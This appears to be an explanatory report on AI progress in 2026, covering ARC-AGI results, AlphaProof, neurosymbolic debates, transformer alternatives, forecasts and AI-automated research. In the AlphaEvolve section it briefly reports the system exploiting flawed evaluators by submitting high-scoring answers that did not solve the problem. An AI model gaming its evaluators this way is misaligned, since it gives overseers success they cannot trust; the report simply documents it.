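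ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how far ahead the leading language models were by November 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in the table, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% (public set) | – |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% (Kaggle) | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
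| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Language models without extra reasoning scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025, according to ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt (quoted in Willison, 2025). Five months earlier, Knoop and Chollet had written in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) that "deep learning is not enough" to win their prize. Models that reason at length have since overtaken the purpose-built hybrid systems.

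The company Imbue built one of those hybrids by having a language model propose code, then keeping and modifying the best attempts. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that the method doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models and set a record of 34% for models with downloadable weights. By August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small model by current standards, had scored 42.4% in ARC Prize's own tests. This follows the pattern Sutton described, in which a clever addition helps until the next general model arrives.

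AlexNot's low price is impressive, but spending more might not improve its results much. In the 16-instruction language, 5,000 times as much computation would extend an exhaustive search to programs only about three instructions longer. An evolutionary search can do better if partly correct programs lead it towards correct ones. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They present AlexNot as a proof of concept, and say that a version of it has rediscovered differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Equations are closer to what scientists need than coloured grids are, because a scientist can read an equation and test it under new conditions.

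### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton used as an example of learning from experience, is also one of the clearest successes of a hybrid. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it searches for a proof in Lean:

1. Lean displays the current state of the proof, which lists what is known and what remains to be proved.
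2. A transformer with 3 billion parameters reads the state, suggests several tactics (commands that carry out a proof step) and estimates how many steps are left.
3. Lean tries each tactic. It rejects invalid ones and returns a new state for the others.
4. A search program uses the network's estimates to choose which state to explore next, and the cycle repeats until nothing remains to be proved.

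For example, one tactic for proving "Q and P" from "P and Q" splits the goal into Q and P, and AlphaProof then has to prove both. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, but for a split goal the system counts only the longest branch. If one part takes three steps and the other five, the score is −5 instead of −8. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. For its main training, a version of Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations didn't match the original problems, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

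For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants of the problem and trained on them before trying again. It solved 33.2% of past non-geometry International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two minutes on one of Google's processors, 43.7% with 12 hours of searching, and 58.3% when it could train for the equivalent of 500 days on one processor.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, after two to three days of training on each. A companion system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini supplied hundreds of guesses, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them.

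Lean made the results certain, but the ideas for the proofs came from the network. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, whereas research involves adding to it. So a system can have a perfect symbolic checker and still lack the ability that Cao considers essential.

General language models have since taken over much of this work by writing Lean code, reading the errors and trying again. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two such agents that each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *AIProver* (2026) cites Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's last theorem. It also cites an expert review in which Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but poor at choosing definitions, and a set of recent research theorems of which no model proved more than 20%.

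### Do today's models already count as neurosymbolic?

Marcus has argued for hybrid systems for 25 years. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he forecast that generative AI "will soon flame out". It didn't, and he now says it succeeded by adopting the hybrid approach he recommended. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he examined leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found at its centre a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then logic. He counts Claude Code, AlphaProof and any model that runs code as neurosymbolic, and says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

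One reader commented on Marcus's post that companies had surrounded their models with such rules almost from the start. OpenAI, for instance, had used simple text matching to flag unwanted output from GPT-3. The reader saw this as an admission that scaling alone had failed, but it also makes Claude Code less of a turning point. A harsher critic, in a Hacker News thread NotInOurNames started in 2025, said researchers had always known that a model able to write any text could write a program for a dedicated logic solver. The critic added that OpenAI had announced its code-writing model openly in 2021.

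Marcus is right about the label because his definition is broad enough to cover any AI system that runs ordinary software, as nearly every useful one now does. But a payroll program also contains hundreds of if-then branches, and nobody thinks its rules explain intelligence. His claim about what caused the improvement is more interesting. Testing it would require running the same model with and without the symbolic parts, and then putting a weaker model in the same software.

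*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) comes close to such a test. Astra invented a compact notation for the state of each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With access to a code interpreter, it wrote maze solvers and planners and checked their predictions against what happened. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

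The scores fit his account less well. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a second set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. It therefore did better when it didn't have to rely on the readable notes, although the hidden reasoning may also contain plenty of symbols. The choice of model mattered even more, as GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

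Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This is evidence against the view that a language model always needs far more experience than a person, at least in small games with fixed rules. As far as is known, nobody gave it the concepts for each game. Astra supports Marcus if "neurosymbolic" means that a system uses symbols, but it supports Sutton if the term means that people should design them.

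Hand-designed hybrids may still be worthwhile where energy use matters. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes one for robots that used almost a hundred times less energy than a competing system, but he concedes that its builders designed it for that particular task.

### Unreasonable Labs and the butterfly wing

Unreasonable Labs, which Cao founded with Markus Buehler, raised $13.5 million in March 2026. Its platform is meant to generate scientific hypotheses using a language model joined to a structured network of relationships and mathematical abstractions, according to *Unreasonable Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026).

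The company says that in an early demonstration, an engineer asked the platform for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, properties that rarely go together. The platform proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and the company says the design worked. Transformer's reporter and her editor then separately gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model. It produced printable files for a similar design that looked passable to them, though they admitted their eyes were untrained. They did not measure either design, so the test provides little evidence about which was better, but it suggests that a model without Cao's additions could come up with the idea.

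Scientists had also been copying butterfly wings for years. Swinburne (2016) announced tiny structures modelled on the wing of one species, but used them to control light. Tohoku University's *Bio-Inspired Structural Design Improves Impact Resistance and Energy Absorption* (2026) describes a strong, light lattice based on the veins of a wing, not its scales. That announcement came a month after Unreasonable's funding. Neither design is the same as the company's sheet. Whether the sheet is new depends on whether "new" means the exact shape, using a wing to make something strong, or borrowing from butterflies at all.

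Mathematics has lists of open problems, but there is no comparable list of sheets that nobody has managed to design. A company could search the literature for earlier versions, but the search would miss unpublished work and similar ideas under other names. It could also give an ordinary model the same request a thousand times. If the butterfly wing came up in 50 of the answers, the symbolic part would deserve little credit. If it never came up, that would be better evidence that the symbolic part contributed, though a different prompt or a newer model might still produce the wing.

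A symbolic system should have an advantage here, since its developers can look up which concepts it started with and which links it added. But Unreasonable's platform also contains a language model. If the language model suggested the butterfly, developers could tell from the record when the idea arrived, but not whether it came from a paper in the training data. An engineer who needs a better sheet can ignore where the idea came from and compare the sheet's strength, stiffness and weight with those of the best one on sale.

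## Replacements for the transformer, and how soon one could arrive

Unreasonable Labs built its platform around an ordinary language model, and AlphaProof and TTT-Discover also rely on transformers. In the interview that 许 published, Tworek called the transformer the bottleneck to faster progress in AI, and he wants to replace it. His start-up is one of several groups looking for a successor, and some large companies already sell models that are only partly transformers.

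### What attention costs

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000. The work in the rest of the network only doubles. Attention's share of the computation therefore grows with length, from a small part for a short text to most of it for a very long one.

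The model also has to keep every key and value until it has finished with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the keys and values for 32,000 tokens at 512 megabytes in one layer of a model with about 7 billion parameters, or 128 megabytes if groups of attention operations share them. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) puts the total across all layers at roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens. Many developers save memory by limiting most layers to the last few thousand tokens, but those layers then miss anything earlier.

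Duman Keles and colleagues proved that attention cannot be computed much faster than in quadratic time if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so the theorem, like the one on edit distance, no longer rules out a faster algorithm. Dubach called the quadratic running time a proved limit of the transformer in March 2026, before the refutation.

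Another weakness is that information passes through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and a hundred. Suppose a text describes 500 swaps of three cups, one of which hides a ball. A person can follow the ball by updating one fact after each swap. A transformer answering immediately must work out the combined effect of all 500 swaps in the layers it has. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind paper on this problem, which gives the example of a model that contradicts itself while hosting a number-guessing game.

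Reasoning models get around the limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap, because every new token gets another pass through the layers. Rohan Anil, who co-founded Core Automation with Tworek, regards this as a patch. According to 机器之心, he objects that the model has to produce its reasoning one token at a time, so harder problems take longer and cost more. But models can prove theorems this way, so for many tasks they can still reach an answer despite their fixed depth, though at greater expense.

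### State-space models and hybrids

A recurrent network reads a text in order and carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. State-space models such as Mamba are modern versions that developers can train in parallel. The memory is a table of numbers S. For each token, the network computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as in attention, and then updates the table and reads from it:

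S_new = γS + vkᵀ

output = S_new q

The term vkᵀ is a table that links the value to the key. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. In Mamba-2, the network computes a new γ for each token. Processing a token takes the same amount of work no matter how much text came before it.

Suppose the memory records that Ann is in room 3 and Ben in room 7, and then Ann moves to room 5. With γ = 1, the update adds the new room to the old one and puts Ann in room 8. With γ = 0.5, it puts her in room 6.5 and also moves Ben to 3.5. A design called Gated DeltaNet fixes this by erasing what the memory holds under a key before writing the new value:

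S_new = αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

α is the rate of fading, β sets how thoroughly the network overwrites, and I is the table that leaves S unchanged when the two are multiplied. When α and β are both 1, Ann is in room 5 and Ben is still in room 7. When α is 1, the update amounts to one step of the test-time training described earlier.

Merrill and colleagues doubled β in the erasing term. The old contents are then multiplied by 1 − 2β, which can be negative, so the network can flip a stored number from +1 to −1 and back. Tracking whether a light switch is on or off requires this flip. With a multiplier limited to between 0 and 1, the stored number could shrink but never change sign.

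A memory of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, so developers usually mix recurrent layers with some attention layers. Merrill and colleagues tested small models on artificial programming problems to see what each kind of layer contributes. Transformers looked up stored bits almost perfectly but failed as the number of updates to a variable grew. Purely recurrent models could follow the updates but got only 68% of the bits right in the hardest lookup test, where guessing would get 50%. On problems that required following updates and then looking up a bit, only the hybrid, which had both kinds of layer, stayed essentially perfect. Without the negative multipliers, its accuracy fell to 57% at 128 updates.

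The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size and training speed. The hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Each DeltaNet layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory, regardless of the text's length. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer.

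| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology questions, after pretraining | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Programming, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Long-text test, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Long-text test, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| The same, without position signals | – | 85.0 |

The paper emphasises a 14-point gain on long text. Six of those points came from the new layers, and the other eight came from removing the signals that give attention layers each token's position, which the team did not try on Olmo 3. The hybrid overtook the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in programming after a later stage of training, but the two models' data differed somewhat in that stage, so the pretraining comparison is fairer.

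To see whether the advantage would last, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models of up to a billion parameters and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each design. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant B in the data penalty was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so low, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as much text to make up for this 12% difference. By extrapolation, the team projects that the transformer would need 1.3 times as much text as the hybrid at a billion parameters and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. For a training run of 10^22 operations, the predicted difference in loss is 0.042 in the hybrid's favour, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

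Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found no such advantage. They compared a transformer with six hybrids, one of which used Gated DeltaNet, and the loss curves were nearly identical. They then limited how far back in the text each kind of layer had access. Limiting the recurrent layers to about 2,000 tokens had little effect, but limiting the attention layers made performance much worse. This suggests that the attention layers were handling nearly all the long-range information, even though the recurrent layers could in principle have helped.

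Their models were much smaller, with at most 477 million parameters apart from the token vectors, and their version of Gated DeltaNet lacked the negative multipliers. Either difference could explain the disagreement. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because its small tests showed the opposite of the trend Merrill and colleagues project. DeltaNet's lead over attention shrank as the network got wider, and attention was slightly ahead at the largest width.

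Companies including Alibaba (Qwen 3.5) and NVIDIA (Nemotron-H) have adopted hybrids anyway. A hybrid that only matched a transformer in quality would still be useful if it processed long documents with less compute. But these models keep attention, predict the next token and train on the same text, so they extend the current approach, much as reasoning models did.

### Diffusion language models

Image generators start with random noise and clean it up in stages. Diffusion language models do something similar with text. In the most common kind, the noise consists of hidden tokens. The program trains the network by hiding a random share of the tokens in a passage and having it predict them from the rest, including the words that come afterwards. To write an answer, the model then works like this:

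1. It starts with a row of blanks.
2. It predicts a token for every blank at once.
3. It keeps the predictions it is surest of and leaves the other places blank.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no blanks remain.

If the model fills in 20 tokens per round, it writes 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds, while an ordinary model needs 1,000 steps. Each round processes the whole row, so the model may do more arithmetic in total, but a processor can do it in parallel. Dubach cites 1,479 tokens per second for Google's Gemini Diffusion. He also reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matched a Llama transformer of the same size and beat GPT-4o on tests of recalling a text backwards.

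Diffusion models take more computation to train than ordinary language models. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026) summarises earlier measurements of how much they need to predict text equally well. Models with hidden tokens needed 16 times as much as ordinary models, those that add noise to continuous numbers needed 20 times as much, and those that replace tokens with random ones needed 23 times as much. The paper reports cutting the 16-fold gap substantially. Some gap is expected because an ordinary model only has to learn to predict text from left to right, whereas a diffusion model has to learn to fill in blanks in any order.

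The harder exercise may be an advantage when text is scarce, because the program hides different tokens each time it goes through a passage, so the model can keep learning from that passage for longer. The October paper cites a study in which models with hidden tokens eventually overtook ordinary ones after repeated passes over limited data. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the random-token kind did best of all the diffusion models when data was the limit, though it derived its scaling laws from models with at most 570 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. If Sutskever is right that developers are running out of text while computing power keeps growing, it could become worthwhile to use more computation to learn from limited data. This would help most in fields with small archives, such as the records of one kind of experiment.

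### Memory Mosaics

Meta's Memory Mosaics changes how attention looks things up. It treats each layer as an associative memory, a store of keys and values that returns the value belonging to the closest key. Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *Memory Mosaics at scale*, compute the output for a key k as a weighted average of the stored values, with weights proportional to

e^(−β × squared distance between k and the stored key)

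Suppose one stored key has the value 10 and is at a squared distance of 0.1 from k, and another has the value 20 and is at a squared distance of 0.6. With β = 2, the memory returns 12.7, a blend of the two values. With β = 10, it returns 10.07, almost exactly the value of the closer key. The network raises β as it stores more pairs, because a large memory is more likely to contain a close match.

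Memory Mosaics uses almost the same formula as ordinary attention, but the same vector serves as key and query, and there are no position signals. Keys summarise the recent past and values summarise what came next, so a single layer can match the present situation to a similar earlier one and predict the same continuation. Each block also has separate memories for recent and older tokens.

Zhang and Bottou trained a 9.9-billion-parameter Memory Mosaics model and an 8.8-billion-parameter transformer on the same trillion tokens. Both averaged 52.2% on 19 common benchmarks. But Memory Mosaics scored 53.4% and the transformer 41.1% on questions about one of many documents in a 32,000-token text. A slightly different transformer, trained on 8 trillion tokens with about seven times the computation, reached only 46.9%.

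Memory Mosaics was also more than ten percentage points better than the transformer at learning to sort sentences into categories from examples in the prompt, and it improved with more examples. When the category names were uninformative labels like "class 1", training the transformer on eight times as much text made it worse at the task. This is some of the better evidence that a different design can improve learning from a few examples, which is close to what Sutskever says models lack. The comparison isn't quite equal, since Memory Mosaics used about 13% more computation per token. It also stores every pair, as attention does, so it doesn't reduce the computing resources needed for long texts, and it loses what it has learned when the text ends.

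### Shazeer and Core Automation

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, announced on June 18, 2026 that he was moving from Google to OpenAI. He had been a technical co-lead for Google's Gemini models, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reports that he will lead research on architecture at OpenAI. It also reports that less than two years earlier, Google had arranged a $2.7 billion deal to bring him and his team back from his start-up.

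字母榜 presents the move as the start of a search for what comes after the transformer, but OpenAI may just want a better transformer. Shazeer did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This greatly reduced the computation needed to run transformers without replacing them.

Core Automation says it is developing architectures that will scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The founders don't insist on discarding the transformer entirely. According to 机器之心, the new design must learn after release without forgetting, and must suit both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which developers now bolt together. Anil says a design has no practical value unless it runs efficiently on real hardware. Another start-up, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180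 million to look for methods that need far less data, possibly without gradient descent. It estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, The Decoder reports.

Tworek told the interviewer in 许's article that nobody has replaced the transformer in nearly a decade partly because the code for a new design was very hard to write. A researcher whose small test succeeded then had to win computing time and a team for a larger one, and many ideas were abandoned along the way. Big companies also had good commercial reasons to keep improving what worked. Now that AI agents write code cheaply, he thinks a small laboratory can revisit the abandoned ideas, and that shortening an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times faster. He thinks such a laboratory would lose if it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic at training transformers.

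He is probably right about the code, but the computation takes as long as before. If an experiment requires 25 days of programming and five days of training, and agents do the programming in one day, the experiment takes six days instead of 30 and research speeds up fivefold. Running small experiments faster helps only if they can identify the right design.

### How much new designs have contributed

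Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from.

Researchers began with a small transformer and undid improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from adopting the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, evidently because some of their effects overlap.

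The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's curve was steeper, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave this breakdown:

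| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes studied | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Measured in logarithms, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. If this is right, one new design did far more than years of small improvements, which is encouraging for people who hope to find another. It also gives us something to compare the candidates with. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold gain equals more than four years of growth, while the largest saving projected for Olmo Hybrid, 1.9-fold, equals five or six months. Olmo Hybrid's exponents were also no better than the transformer's, so there is no sign yet that its advantage will keep growing as the transformer's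 did.

The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the team's total, though Whitfill argued in 2025 that it may be about ten times too high. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and training data, and Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argued in September 2026 that most pretraining progress is coming from data.

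*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively established, which seems too strong for evidence from such small models. But it draws an important conclusion. If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, inventing many of them quickly won't achieve much until developers have the computing power to use them.

This is also a problem for Core Automation. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design whose advantage grows with scale may look no better than the old one in a small test, or even worse. A laboratory that ran thousands of small experiments might therefore discard the design it was looking for. It can reduce this risk by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing how quickly they improve with scale, but estimates from small models are uncertain, as the disagreement over hybrids shows.

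### Alexander's forecast

People who think AGI needs a new paradigm often conclude that it must be far off. Scott Alexander disputed this in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. If a method has been dominant for T years, the rule gives the chance that it stays dominant for at least t more as

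T / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the method's lifetime. There is then a 25% chance that more than three quarters of that lifetime has already passed, in which case the time left is less than a third of the time so far. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of a successor within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, which makes it 16 years old:

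| Chance of a successor | Transformer | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 1 year | within 1.8 years |
| 25% | within 3 years | within 5.3 years |
| 50% | within 9 years | within 16 years |
| 90% | within 81 years | within 144 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as large as these should see a 25% chance of it happening in the next three to five years. People who believe scaling is enough expect AGI at about the same time.

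Lindy's law bases its estimate only on a method's age, so it ignores other evidence. Investors have put billions into alternatives, which should shorten the wait, but many researchers have already tried to replace the transformer and failed. The estimate also depends on the date from which the transformer's age is counted. A different method gives similar numbers. If changes on this scale arrive at random at a steady rate, one change in the 16 years since 2010 implies a 17% chance of another within three years. Counting deep learning as well as the transformer makes two changes and raises the chance to 31%. So 25% is reasonable, but only as a rough estimate.

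That figure covers only the next big advance, and AGI might need two. Hassabis, for instance, speaks of one or two missing ideas. If big advances arrive once every eight years on average, the chance of at least one within five years is 46%, but the chance of at least two is only 13%. The next advance might also improve AI greatly without supplying what AGI needs.

### From invention to use

Alexander expects a new design to spread quickly once someone finds it. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. Early tests of hybrids support his view, since Olmo Hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 on the same kind of equipment. Researchers also tend to look for designs that suit existing processors, because they can test those.

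A more radical successor might not suit current hardware so well. The transformer succeeded partly because a graphics processor can train it on thousands of tokens in parallel. An agent like Sutton's, which learns from one step before taking the next, gives the processor much less to do at once. Developers would also have to learn how to train the new design. They found out only in 2022 that they had been training transformers on too little text, and Gundlach and colleagues think working out how best to scale another design might take a similar effort. A delay of a year or two seems more likely than an immediate switch.

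Alexander also argues that the big laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If it stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, before progress resumed where it had left off. He therefore thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can reach AGI.

Reasoning models arrived just as people began to worry about pretraining, but they fit this account less well than that timing suggests, because OpenAI had been working towards them for years. The switch was quick because the company had not waited for progress to stall. If every laboratory waited, the existing proposals would be untested at the scale where their advantages might appear, and sorting through them could take much longer than a few months.

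The laboratories seem to be hedging. OpenAI hired Shazeer for architecture research while its existing models were still improving, and Alibaba replaced most of the attention in Qwen 3.5 without waiting for scaling to fail. They readily adopt changes that work with their existing data, training methods and processors. A design that needed new versions of all three would have to offer a much larger gain before a company abandoned a model it could still improve. A start-up with far less computing power would probably have to show first that such a design worked.

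## AI systems that carry out AI research

AI systems may find the transformer's successor themselves. Transformer reports that some researchers expect scaled-up language models to fall short of AGI but become good enough at research to invent whatever is missing. Marblestone gave continual learning as an example. Scaling may never give a model that ability directly, he said, but a model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". In that case, Sutskever and LeCun could be right that AI needs a new method, but scaling language models could still be the quickest way to find one.

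Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then continues the research. Google has had a weak form of it since at least 2025.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the system behind some of the mathematical records that TTT-Discover tried to beat, in May 2025. It improves computer programs by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any version of the first. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

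1. It picks several earlier versions from its records, including some with high scores and some that take a different approach.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, and a Gemini model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it, starting with cheap tests so that bad versions fail early.
4. AlphaEvolve adds promising versions to its records and starts again.

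One of AlphaEvolve's first tasks was to write a short formula for choosing which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. If a job takes two of a machine's eight free processors but all 8 gigabytes of its free memory, the other six processors sit idle, because no other job can run without memory. The evaluator tested the formula in a simulator based on past workloads. Google DeepMind said the formula had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

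AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrices in an operation used to train Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for this kind of work. In a separate test, AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used program for computing attention by up to 32.5%.

Google measured the first two gains on systems it uses, so they are more convincing than benchmark scores, but they are small. Speeding up one operation by 23% cut training time by only 1% because that operation took up about 5% of the total. If computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a 1% saving equals less than three days of that growth. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of this size. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that using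 them to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve took months.

Later results have mostly been in mathematics. In November 2025, Terence Tao and three co-authors tried the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several. It was also good at finding mistakes in evaluators, for example by submitting an answer that scored highly without solving the problem. Google has since built the method into a tool for scientists. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes a prototype, Computational Discovery, that generates and scores thousands of versions of a program.

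### Discovery Loop

In AlphaEvolve, a person decides what to improve and how to score it. Jeff Dean, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and became Google's chief scientist, wants agents to take over more of the research. He left Google in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Its agents are meant to propose an experiment, run it, study the results and try again, with thousands of experiments running at once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The company is starting by improving its own machine learning, where experiments need only computers and an improvement can speed up later experiments. It hopes to move on to better medicines and cheaper solar energy.

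In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, took part. LeCun also invested, although his own company is pursuing a different method. Within days of its launch, Discovery Loop had started building its own systems for storing code, scheduling jobs and coordinating agents. Dean says these give the company complete control over its experiments and let it use the results to improve its systems automatically.

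He also said that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that, "based on various metrics", it is at least ten times as productive per person as what its founders have seen elsewhere. He didn't define a loop or say how many of the 5,000 improved anything. The total is enormous if each loop is a complete research project, but small if each is one change to one program, since TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem.

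Dean didn't name the metrics behind the tenfold figure either, or say which organisations he was comparing. Discovery Loop has 43 carefully chosen employees and new software, while a large company has to maintain old systems and support customers. Discovery Loop also has about $28 million in funding per employee, and Dean says it runs experiments on a scale similar to much larger organisations. If each employee has ten times the usual computing power, the company could run ten times as many experiments per person without better agents. That would not be a productivity gain, because computing power is one of the inputs. The company has begun to share early results with a few companies, but it hasn't published any that would allow a fair comparison.

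### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has published much more about its own research. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

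By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though researchers' computing power had also grown a lot. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

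OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

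A simple example shows how much these rates matter. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes, and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task alone. The average time a researcher spends is then 0.75 hours plus three hours times the failure rate:

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task |
|---|---|
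| 23% (all two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 3.1 hours |
| 46% (the same, October) | 2.4 hours |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.4 hours |
| 25% (inference code) | 3.0 hours |

With these assumptions, handing over every task would have wasted a little time in March and saved about a fifth of the time in October. Real researchers do better because they can choose which tasks to hand over, do other work while they wait and use parts of a failed attempt. But because researchers choose the tasks, the success rate is hard to interpret. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned to avoid the agents' weaknesses. OpenAI's September figures also relied on an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks it was unsure about.

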